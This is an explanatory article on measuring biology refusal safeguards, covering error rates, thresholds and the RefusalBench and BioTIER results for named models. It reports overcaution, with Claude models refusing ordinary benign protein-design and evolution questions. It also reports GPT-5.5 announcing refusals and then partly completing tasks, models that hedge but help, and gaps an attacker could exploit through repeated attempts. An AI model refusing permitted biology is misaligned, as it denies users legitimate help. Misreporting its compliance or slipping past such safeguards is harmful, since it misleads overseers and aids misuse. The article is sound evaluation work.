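# Measuring the trade-off between usefulness and misuse risk in biology refusal safeguards

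## Refusal safeguards for biology and how their errors are counted

A refusal safeguard is any part of an AI system that withholds or alters an answer because the answer might help someone do harm. General-purpose assistants like ChatGPT and Claude have such safeguards for biology. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text, including scientific papers, and generate replies to written requests. An assistant that can explain an immune response to a student might also help someone build a biological weapon, so developers block some biology requests. In practice, they also block some requests from people with ordinary reasons to ask. Judging a safeguard requires counting both the dangerous requests and the legitimate requests it blocks.

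### Why developers restrict some biology

AI developers also worry about fraud, malware and propaganda, but Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for paying biology special attention. Unlike most weapons, a virus could spread far beyond its first target. And cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised reagent kits and easily available laboratory equipment have lowered material barriers that had incidentally protected the public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers the danger a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about how large it is.

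Much of the restriction is precautionary. In July 2025 OpenAI put biological safeguards around ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and uses tools, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A year later Anthropic made the stronger claim that its model Claude Fable 5, without safeguards, could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not get anywhere else. Both companies were assessing their own products.

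The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the threat as misuse by attackers who have legitimate access to the system. Checking who has an account is therefore not enough, and the safeguard has to rely mostly on what people ask.

Most of the biology questions users ask are probably harmless. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioTIER* that only a tiny fraction of the tens of millions of published biomedical articles deals with matters that could contribute to a catastrophe. This describes the literature rather than users, but students, clinicians and working biologists surely outnumber would-be attackers by a wide margin.

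The difficulty lies in dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. A hostile user can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

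OpenAI's taxonomy for ChatGPT agent has three main categories. Biological weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers assistance that would materially help someone design, modify or propagate a self-replicating agent, and OpenAI concedes that this includes vaccine and drug research. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not equip anyone to run an experiment. The disputes are about the second category, since hardly anyone objects to refusing the first or answering the third.

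### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacy student asks an assistant why doctors avoid giving live vaccines to patients with weak immune systems. The access path is everything her request passes through before she sees a response, including the provider's filters, the model, and any safeguard that another party has added later.

The first safeguard is an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller automated system that sorts text into categories. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless prompts and replies. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT agent has two tiers. A fast classifier picks out content related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then assigns that content to a category of the threat taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it. The student's question would trigger the first tier because it is about biology, but the second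 should let it through.

Filters often check more than the user's question. On Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks extend to stored memory, web search results and files, so a virology chapter that a student attached last week could cause a block today.

If no filter intervenes, the model writes a reply. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every request for weaponization help and to give no detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use topics. A refusal written by the model, such as "I can't help with that", is a model refusal, while a block imposed by the provider's filter is a provider refusal. The student may not notice the difference, but an engineer fixing the problem would have to work on a different component in each case.

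An output filter then checks the reply, sometimes while it is still appearing on the screen, and can cut it off partway. A university or software company that builds its own service on a provider's model can also add a downstream safeguard, a moderator that receives only what the provider let through. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) gives such moderators four actions, in order of increasing severity: allow, warn, redact, and refuse. None of these can restore an answer that the provider has withheld.

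The student might get a full answer, a hedged answer, a redacted answer, a refusal, or a fallback. A hedged answer addresses her question but omits substance or buries it in caveats. A redacted answer has passages missing. In a fallback, the system hands her request to a less capable model. By default, Fable 5 passes flagged biology requests to another Claude model, Opus 5, and notifies the user. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, which can also block the request. If the user turns off this switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Outside developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up.

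The refusal rate depends on which responses count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 13,000 model responses to protein-design prompts into five classes, from compliance to outright refusal. About 30% were refusals on a strict count, and about 47% when hedged and empty replies were included.

Intervention is a broader term for any action other than delivering the answer unchanged. Fallbacks and warnings count as interventions, but a hedge the model wrote into its own reply does not. Mahato cautions that one cannot tell from the label "redacted" what information is still in an answer.

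### Two errors and the rates that describe them

A safeguard can stop a benign request, or it can let a dangerous one through. Statisticians call the first error a false positive and the second a false negative, using "positive" as doctors do when a test detects a disease. Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

True positive rate = dangerous requests stopped ÷ all dangerous requests

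Benign intervention rate (B) = benign requests stopped or altered ÷ all benign requests

The true positive rate is also called sensitivity or recall. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous requests that the system answers, so a system with a true positive rate of 90% has a false negative rate of 10%.

A total refusal rate combines refusals of dangerous and benign requests, which can hide nearly all the useful information. For example, suppose two hypothetical systems are each tested on 100 dangerous and 100 benign requests.

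| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Benign requests stopped | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Total refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate minus benign rate | +0.80 | −0.80 |

Systems A and B have the same total refusal rate, but System A does roughly what its developer wants, while System B refuses the students and helps the attackers.

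The last row of the table is Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It ranges from −1 to 1. A perfect system scores 1, and a system that stops both groups at the same rate scores 0, whether that rate is 2% or 98%.

Selectivity, S, applies the same subtraction to matched prompts. It is the intervention rate on riskier prompts minus the rate on benign prompts that match them in everything but risk. S equals J when the riskier prompts are the ones that should be stopped, but whether they should be is a policy judgement. Weidener and colleagues compute J by counting every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a true positive, even though those prompts keep a legitimate research setting and a reasonable biologist might want many of them answered. Calling the number selectivity avoids assuming that the system was right to refuse.

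Neither number should be reported alone. A system that stops 90% of risky prompts and 40% of benign ones has a selectivity of 0.5, and so does one that stops 60% and 10%, but the second is a quarter as likely to block the pharmacy student's benign prompt. Mahato therefore reports B and S separately. Mahato also splits S into the part due to the provider and the part due to any added safeguard, because readers can't tell from the final outcome alone which component produced it.

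### When hostile requests are rare

Error rates don't measure how many requests are dangerous. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100,000 biology requests are hostile, and a filter stops 90% of hostile requests and 5% of benign ones, which gives it a fairly high J of 0.85. The filter stops 9 of the 10 hostile requests and about 5,000 of the 99,990 benign ones, so only about 0.2% of its blocks are correct.

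The filter's precision is the share of its blocks that are correct, and at such low numbers it depends almost entirely on B. Raising the true positive rate from 90% to 100% would add one correct block. Cutting B from 5% to 1% would remove 4,000 wrong ones and raise precision to about 0.9%.

For the same reason, precision measured on a test set does not carry over to live traffic. OpenAI reported a precision of 0.647 and a recall of 0.838 for the reasoning monitor on ChatGPT agent, using a deliberately hard set of examples that included past failures and borderline cases. With the same error rates, the monitor would have had lower precision on a set with a smaller proportion of dangerous examples.

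A filter that is wrong 99.8% of the time it fires can still be justified, because precision doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Let h be the expected harm averted by stopping one hostile request, and c the harm done by stopping one benign request. The invented filter stops 9 hostile requests and 5,000 benign ones, so it is worth having if 9h exceeds 5,000c, which means h must be more than about 556 times c. If a wrong block wastes ten minutes of somebody's day, h must be at least about 93 hours of lost time. A one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a loss of a billion hours would be enough, since its expected value is 100 hours.

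This argument can be taken too far, though, because h is the harm of an attack multiplied by the chance that this particular refusal would have prevented it. That chance may be very small, since the hostile user may lack a laboratory or may find the same information elsewhere. The loss c can also be greater than ten minutes, because a block that derails work on a treatment harms people's health. Still, low precision alone cannot show whether a refusal safeguard is worthwhile without estimates of h and c. A fallback is appealing because it lowers c by still giving the student an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

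Counting errors by request also leaves out persistence. OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker would need to use the assistant over weeks or months. If someone needs three answers and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, all three get through one time in a thousand. If one answer is enough and the person can try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, so neither figure is a forecast, but the same 90% filter can look strong or weak depending on how many answers an attacker needs and how many attempts they can make. This is one reason OpenAI reviews and bans accounts in addition to blocking answers.

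### What a threshold does

Most classifiers produce a score, for example between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated danger of a text. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system intervenes. Lowering the threshold stops more requests of both kinds. One classifier might behave as follows on the same 100,000 requests, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Hostile requests stopped | Benign requests stopped |
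|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 of 10 | about 1,000 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | about 5,000 (5%) |
| 0.3 | 9.5 of 10, on average | about 12,000 (12%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches three more hostile requests, with about 1,300 extra benign blocks for each. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches another half a hostile request on average, with about 14,000 extra benign blocks per additional hostile request caught. Youden's J is highest at 0.5, but J weights the two error rates equally and doesn't account for how rare attackers are or how much harm they could do, so its peak doesn't make 0.5 the right choice. A deployer might instead set an intervention budget, the highest benign intervention rate it will accept, and pick a threshold that stays within it.

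OpenAI set the threshold of its first-tier classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content and accepted the resulting false alarms. False alarms at this tier do fairly little harm, since they only send a conversation to the second monitor for closer inspection, whereas content that the first tier misses never gets there. The company says that it also favoured recall over precision in the second tier, where mistakes do affect users, and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

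Changing the threshold doesn't make the classifier better at telling the two groups apart. It only moves the system along a curve, which statisticians draw by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. A better classifier has a better curve. For example, a retrained version of the invented classifier might stop 95% of hostile requests and 2% of benign ones, improving on both of the old version's rates at a threshold of 0.5. Anthropic sought this kind of improvement when it rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it in the summer of 2026. The company still keeps a safety margin by having the classifier block some requests that are very likely benign.

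The first systematic tests for needless refusal were outside biology and used models that are now obsolete. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that newer models could already answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions, and introduced 80,000 new machine-generated prompts. Across 32 models, it measured a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones, about what one would expect if developers had mostly been moving along the trade-off curve. Measuring selectivity requires holding a scientific task constant while changing only the biological risk of its subject, and neither test does this.

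## RefusalBench and the comparison of matched prompts

*RefusalBench* presents the same scientific task three times, changing only the protein. Weidener and colleagues assembled 141 prompts in 47 such triples and tested 19 models on them in May 2026. All the prompts are about protein design, the use of software to create new proteins or improve existing ones, for instance as drugs or industrial enzymes. Researchers have begun to let LLMs run this software, so a refusal can halt a project partway through.

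### One task, three targets

Each triple has a benign, a borderline and a dual-use version, classified by target protein. A target is dual-use if it is on the US government's list of select agents (dangerous pathogens and toxins), is on the export-control lists of the Australia Group (a group of countries that coordinate such controls), or comes from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest levels. Benign prompts name human proteins that meet none of these criteria. The paper describes some borderline prompts as concerning level 3 organisms, so the line between borderline and dual-use is less clear than the line between benign and borderline.

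An invented example about binder design shows how a triple works. A binder is a protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target. The benign prompt asks for a binder against PD-L1, a human protein that several cancer drugs block. The dual-use prompt asks in the same words for a binder against ricin, a castor-bean toxin on the select-agent list. The borderline prompt names a protein from a less tightly controlled pathogen. If a model helps with PD-L1 and refuses ricin, the wording of the task can't explain the difference. In RefusalBench, prompt lengths did not differ significantly between tiers, and no technical keyword appeared in only one tier.

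The triples cover eight kinds of task, from predicting a protein's structure to making a protein more stable. Before testing any model, the authors ranked these tasks by how directly someone could act on the answer.

A separate set of 15 control prompts tests whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests. Their targets come from the dual-use tier, but each prompt states a harmful aim, asks for something a person could act on, and omits any defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose. RefusalBench keeps the prompt texts private and sets 95% as the minimum refusal rate expected of a well-behaved model. Eight of the 19 models met that mark, while three each refused in only one of 75 responses.

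### How the responses were graded

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the authors sent each prompt to each model five times. They then placed every response on a five-step compliance ladder:

| Class | What the response does | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does the task without restrictions | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance | Does the task but leaves out substance, with explicit caveats | 15.8% |
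| Indirect refusal | Deflects, or does a different or narrower task | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | Declines | 29.1% |
| Non-responsive | Is empty, cut off or off-topic for other reasons | 1.3% |

The paper defines strict refusal in three different ways. The definition in the methods section covers direct refusals and non-responsive replies, the one in the results covers direct and indirect refusals, and the one in the supplement covers all three. The choice makes little difference overall, since adding the non-responsive replies raises the rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

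Three language models, from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, judged the responses, and the majority label was used. A different pair of judges labelled the responses from NVIDIA's own model, which was a late addition to the models tested. The three judges gave three different labels to 257 of 12,684 responses, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the type of refusal. A human expert reviewed a tenth of the disputed responses. This review did not cover cases in which the judges agreed but were wrong, and such errors do happen. In a later side experiment, a substitute judge labelled 58% of the replies it saw as non-responsive, including long technical answers.

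When a provider's filter blocked a request, RefusalBench received a content-filter marker instead of text. It automatically recorded this as a direct refusal on safety policy grounds, without sending it to the judges.

### Refusal rates and two versions of J

Strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model included as a reference point, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi barely distinguished between benign and dual-use prompts, refusing in 91.5% of responses to the former and 95.3% of responses to the latter, yet a ranking by refusal rate would put it first for safety. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ranked seventh on refusal rate and first on Youden's J.

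In the paper, J is the strict refusal rate on the 47 dual-use prompts minus the rate on the 47 benign prompts, with 235 responses to each set. It excludes the borderline and control prompts. On their public leaderboard, however, Weidener and colleagues subtract the benign rate from the refusal rate on the 15 control prompts, which have 75 responses. They call this the paper's headline metric there, but the abstract's figure of 0.787 for Grok comes from the dual-use prompts.

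| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Controls refused | J in the paper | J on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.23 |
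| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.09 |

The choice of which prompts count as positives hardly affects the Claude models, which refused every dual-use prompt and every control. It greatly changes the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranks eighth in the paper and third on the leaderboard. GPT-5.4 Mini drops from fifth in the paper to nineteenth on the leaderboard. Only the paper's version measures selectivity between matched prompts, because the controls differ from the benign prompts in purpose and wording as well as in target. The paper prefers its version for that reason and considers it the harder test, but acknowledges that a single J is underspecified unless one says which prompts count as positives.

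Small differences in J mean little. DeepSeek R1 has the only negative score, −0.004, which comes from a single refusal among its 235 responses to benign prompts. The paper's confidence intervals are also too narrow because they treat the five responses to each prompt as independent, though a model that refuses a prompt once will usually refuse it again. The paper gives an interval of 27% to 39% for Opus 4.5's benign refusal rate, but counting each of the 47 prompts once would widen it to roughly 21% to 47%.

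### The change in Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behaved almost identically on the benchmark. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that its predecessors had refused, plus 23 more. A prompt counted as refused if the model refused it in most of its five trials. Of the additional refusals, 21 were of benign prompts and two were of borderline ones. J fell by 65%, from 0.67 to 0.23, while the dual-use refusal rate stayed at 100%.

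Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration and say it didn't make the model safer. Greater biological ability doesn't seem to explain the change, since Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7's ability effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6's. The evidence that the change made the model less useful is strong, but the evidence that it didn't make the model safer is weaker, because a model that already refuses every dual-use prompt can't improve on this test. The benchmark also contains no disguised or adversarial requests, which a stricter filter might be meant to catch.

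The leaderboard has since added Opus 4.8, which refused in 57% of its responses to benign prompts and scored 0.43 on the leaderboard's version of J. Two of the three judges had changed by then, so RefusalBench advises caution in comparing it with the earlier models. The change in judges probably matters less for Claude than for other models, because most Claude refusals are filter markers that no judge reads.

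### From the model to the access path

To estimate how much the provider matters, RefusalBench uses a logistic regression, a statistical model of a yes-or-no outcome, that adjusts for task type and risk tier. The estimated odds ratio for Anthropic was 21.03, which means that the odds of refusal (the number of refusals divided by the number of other responses) were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest.

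The 95% confidence interval is 14.58 to 30.34 when adjusted for similarity among responses to the same prompt, and 5.70 to 77.55 when adjusted for similarity among responses from the same model. The wider interval is the better guide because the comparison is between Anthropic's models and other developers' models, so thousands of responses from four Claude models and 14 others amount to only 18 cases. The paper acknowledges this. Even the lower end of the wider interval, 5.70, is a large effect.

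An odds ratio of 21 doesn't mean that Claude is 21 times as likely to refuse. It also averages over very different gaps:

| Tier | Anthropic models refused | Other models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 25.2% |

These raw rates give an odds ratio of about 5 for benign prompts and about 68 for borderline ones. The ratio has no finite value for dual-use prompts because Anthropic's models never complied with them. Excluding the dual-use tier lowered the adjusted estimate to 12.91. The study found no sign that a model's country of origin predicted refusal, but with only one European model in the panel, it could have missed a moderate effect.

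Weidener and colleagues attribute the Anthropic effect to the access path rather than the model's trained weights. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 strict refusals (99.8%) carry the same reason code, "safety policy". They take this as a sign that the refusals come from a few standard templates. Refusals that the model decided case by case would presumably carry more varied reasons, such as the danger of a particular pathogen.

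The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because RefusalBench assigned that code automatically whenever a filter marker came back, which partly explains why the code is nearly uniform. The markers are more informative. According to the paper, every Anthropic refusal on the control prompts came back as a filter marker, as did the overwhelming majority in a follow-up experiment.

That follow-up varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. It tested five models on a subset of 36 prompts, with no system prompt and with three others, including one that told the model to refuse when in doubt. Amazon's Nova Pro went from refusing nothing to refusing 86.7%. Opus 4.7 stayed between 94.4% and 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 80.6% and 87.2%. A filter that sits in front of the model and is largely unaffected by the developer's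 instructions would explain these stable rates, but so would firmly trained refusal behavior in the model itself. Telling Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed researcher raised its refusals of benign prompts from 41.7% to 61.7%.

The similar benign refusal rates of three different Claude models are further evidence of a provider filter. The rates were 32.9% for Opus 4.5, 33.3% for Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for Sonnet 4.6, as one would expect if the same filter screened prompts to all three. Mahato later reused the 47 triples to test added safeguards on Opus 4.5, recorded provider refusals separately, and found that the provider had blocked all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute et al., 2026) also found that provider filters triggered most refusals in multi-step agents.

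None of this shows what the Claude models would do without the filters. According to the RefusalBench paper, firmly attributing a refusal to the filter or the model requires data from a provider interface that reports the two separately. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* lists classifier blocks as a separate type with their own stop reason (a code that indicates to software why a reply ended), so a benchmark that connects directly to Anthropic can record at least some of this data.

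### Models that hedge but help

A count of refusals misses partial compliance. Nine of the 18 models in this part of the analysis, which excludes Llama, showed a pattern called "hedge-but-help": they refused in fewer than half of their responses to dual-use prompts and partially complied in at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest case, with partial compliance in 64.3% of its dual-use responses. DeepSeek R1 partially complied in 36.2% and never refused outright.

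A response may acknowledge a risk and then supply the useful information anyway. Nobody has yet graded the content of these responses, so it is unclear how often this happens. Some may be complete instructions with a disclaimer, and others may steer the user to harmless background. Grading is planned for the next version of the benchmark.

Much of the hedging seems to have little to do with safety. Only 32.4% of the 540 partial answers in this group carried a reason code for safety policy, misuse or biosecurity. Other codes cover gaps in the model's knowledge or missing details in the prompt. Across all models, partial compliance and indirect refusal together were more common on benign prompts (18.0%) than on dual-use ones (13.5%). The 10% cut-off is also lenient, since DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 qualify with 11.5% each.

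Hedging still affects how J should be interpreted. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full, unhedged answers to the same share of dual-use requests, 16.2%. Grok refused nearly all the rest, while Gemini mostly answered in part, so Grok's J is 0.787 and Gemini's is 0.132. This gap is mostly a matter of style if Gemini's partial answers omit the dangerous details, but a real difference in safety if they include them.

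### Whether a dual-use refusal is a correct one

The person making the invented request for a binder against ricin may well be developing an antidote, since a protein that attaches to a toxin can stop it from working, and many antitoxins work this way. Under the paper's J, a model gets the same credit for refusing this request as for refusing to help a poisoner.

The benchmark's design makes this problem hard to avoid because it assigns the risk label by target, regardless of what the user wants to do with that target. Other tasks in the set change the target protein itself, and a request to do that to a toxin is harder to justify on medical grounds. Refusing either kind of request raises J by the same amount. In *BioTIER*, Marshall and colleagues instead had experts judge the information requested.

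A system that helped with antidotes and refused whenever a user stated a harmful aim would score close to 1 on the leaderboard and close to 0 in the paper. On strict refusals alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to this pattern, refusing 96% of controls and 17% of dual-use prompts. This could be seen as good judgement, or as a weakness, because hostile users rarely state their aims and a safeguard that relies on stated purpose will miss the people it is meant to stop. A provider that can't check who is asking may reasonably treat some targets as sensitive whatever the user says.

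Which view is right depends on the task, the target and the user, and can't be determined from J. A high J shows that an access path responds to the target's risk label. This is useful to know because a system that ignores the label is unlikely to take special care with dangerous targets. But a high J doesn't show that the refusals were right. The authors concede that independent experts would have to judge whether each refusal was warranted, yet they call Grok the best-calibrated model.

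The benign refusals are easier to interpret, since few people would defend a general policy of refusing work on ordinary human proteins. The rate still depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Anthropic's models refused in 10.1% of responses to benign prompts on structure prediction, 83.6% on enzyme design and 100% on making proteins more stable. Their J would be about 0.90 on structure prediction and zero on stability. Anthropic might reply that some methods are sensitive whatever the target. That would fit the pattern of refusals, which rose roughly in line with RefusalBench's ranking of how directly someone could act on the answer.

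Other benchmarks in the same field can therefore give very different figures. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests whether models can operate protein-design tools. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all ten runs of all nine tasks, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused none.

Weidener and colleagues list further limits. They ran the main test with one system prompt and one randomness setting, and five trials are too few to characterise rare refusals. To avoid having models grade related models, they used no judge models from Asian developers, which may have biased some labels. They also did not test the models against users who try to defeat the safeguards.

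The authors work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, an AI-for-science company. Firms that build research tools on other companies' models lose work when those models refuse, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise needless refusals. The prompts, code and graded results of the main test are public, so others can check the counts and relabel the dual-use prompts. For the 15 controls, outsiders can see only the selection criteria and the verdicts.

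## BioTIER and the comparison of 52 models

BioTIER labels a request by the information the user wants, rather than by the protein named, as RefusalBench does. Marshall and colleagues released it in July 2026 with results for 52 models from ten developers. Its 542 prompts range from enzyme kinetics to epidemiology. The authors think an assistant should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the benchmark, reports in its post *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that 15 experts with doctorates or equivalent training wrote the prompts by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds.

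### Three sets of prompts and who should get an answer

| Set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow band of knowledge most useful for causing mass harm | Nobody, except researchers checking that developers have removed it |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research knowledge with real scientific uses that someone could also misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
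| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, plus harmless questions close to the restricted topics | Everyone |

For the catastrophe set, Marshall and colleagues recommend that, in addition to refusals, developers remove such material from training data so that safeguards have less to withhold. For the dual-use set, they propose giving access to verified users. A separate tag marks the 174 restricted prompts that concern select agents, and a provider could use it to block those prompts even for verified scientists. Marshall and colleagues admit that verification is hard to run because people share passwords, impostors fake affiliations, institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff, and someone who has proved their identity may still intend harm.

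BioTIER treats every user as an unverified member of the public, so it counts refusing any dual-use prompt as correct. As in RefusalBench, this applies even when the user is a scientist with a good reason to ask. Dual-use prompts make up 37% of the 398 restricted prompts. They include some about laboratory safety paperwork, because such documents could help someone obtain controlled materials.

The restricted and benign prompts are also not matched pairs. The benign ones tend to be shorter and more conceptual, partly because the authors wrote many of them to mark the safe side of the line. A system that refused requests just for being long and practical would get some credit for telling the two groups apart. The gap between the two refusal rates therefore doesn't isolate the effect of risk, which the RefusalBench triples are meant to do.

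### How BioTIER scores a reply

Marshall and colleagues sent each prompt to each model ten times, as a single message without tools, and averaged the results. They used the highest publicly available reasoning settings or allowed a generous amount of reasoning text.

If the stop reason from the provider's interface is a refusal or a content filter, the reply counts as a refusal and isn't judged. Otherwise three small models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, vote on whether the reply contains the specific content the user asked for. The three agreed on about 96% of the replies they graded, and their agreement with human graders was similar. If the reply is empty but the model's reasoning is readable, the judges grade the reasoning instead. If both are empty, the reply counts as a refusal, even though a technical failure can be the cause.

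Under this rule, a partial answer or one with warnings counts as an answer, and a page of generic background counts as a refusal, whatever the tone. Much of the hedging that RefusalBench put in its own class would count as answering here. Replies that decline and then help also count as answers. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on multi-step biology tasks, the model sometimes announced a refusal and then completed part of the task. A grader that searched for the words "I can't help with that" would have scored those replies as safe.

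### Results on both axes

The table shows results from the first runs, which took place between April and June 2026. Where the paper reports benign answering for a group of models, the table gives the group's range.

| Model | Restricted requests refused | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86–89% |
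| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | about 98–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | about 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 98–100% |

The 52 models differed greatly in how many harmful prompts they refused, but most answered more than 98% of the benign ones. Nearly all the needless refusals came from Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models.

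Newer models generally refuse more. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused roughly 9% to 12% of restricted requests, and its Gemini 3 models refused 45% to 54% in their first runs. But a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41.1%, because Anthropic reserves its strongest biological protections for its more capable models. Among open-weight models (those whose trained weights anyone can download and run), OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%.

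Even the models that refuse best share a gap in one theme of the catastrophe set. Most of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts in this theme. Sonnet 4.6 answered six, nearly half of the 14 restricted prompts it usually let through. Marshall and colleagues, who keep the theme anonymous for safety, call it a blind spot. It may be one, or developers may have considered the topic and decided differently from BioTIER's experts what to restrict. Outsiders can't judge which, because only developers and vetted researchers can get access to the prompts.

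### Where the needless refusals fall

Sonnet 4.6's score of 76.3% means that it refused almost a quarter of the harmless biology questions on this test, which is not a sample of what people ask. Ten of the 24 benign themes are deliberately close to the restricted material, covering subjects like virology, biosafety rules and the history of weapons programmes. Each theme has six prompts, so 60 of the 144 benign prompts are near the boundary and 84 are ordinary biology. Adding up the paper's counts by theme gives the following split, where a prompt counts as refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten runs.

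| Model | Near-boundary prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 7 of 84 (8%) |

Any classifier makes most of its mistakes near its threshold, and a harmless question about how viruses evolve shares its subject and vocabulary with harmful ones. Anthropic's way of drawing the line probably adds to these mistakes. Marshall and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the models' refusal patterns differ. The largest difference, accounting for 61% of the variation, was how often a model refuses. The next, accounting for 10%, was related to whether a prompt was practical or conceptual, and it separated Anthropic's models from recent ones by OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones. That interpretation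 is based on a moderate correlation of 0.36.

OpenAI's models seem to block requests by how practical they are rather than by subject. In long conversations with the pre-release GPT-5.5, SecureBio's biologists found that it would discuss dual-use topics at a high level but withhold practical detail. Most of BioTIER's near-boundary prompts are conceptual, so this approach allows them, whereas blocking by subject would not. However, SecureBio thought that high-level guidance, though of limited use to a novice, might still help an experienced person plan.

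For an ordinary user, then, 76.3% overstates the burden. If f is the share of a person's biology questions that fall near the boundary, the counts for Sonnet 4.6 imply

needless refusal rate ≈ 38% × f + 12% × (1 − f)

Someone with 5% of their questions near the boundary would have about 13% of all their questions refused. For a virologist with 80% near the boundary, about 33% would be refused, which is higher than the headline figure. These estimates are rough because ten refusals out of 84 give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 21%, and prompts written by experts are probably more technical than most people's questions.

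SecureBio describes the needless refusals as judgement errors at the edge of risk. That description fits about 70% of Sonnet 4.6's needless refusals and 75% of Opus 4.7's, but the edge includes a good deal of standard coursework. Sonnet 4.6 refused five of the six questions on pathogen evolution, which covers mutation, natural selection and genetic drift. Consistent with its behaviour on RefusalBench, it also refused three of the six on protein engineering, which BioTIER classes as ordinary biology. Both Claude models did better on medical questions, usually answering all six on diagnostics and surveillance, including one on how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those left by an infection.

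### What changed between May and July

On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues reran four models with the same prompts and grading. The earlier runs took place between 11 and 28 May.

| Model | Restricted requests refused, May | Restricted requests refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

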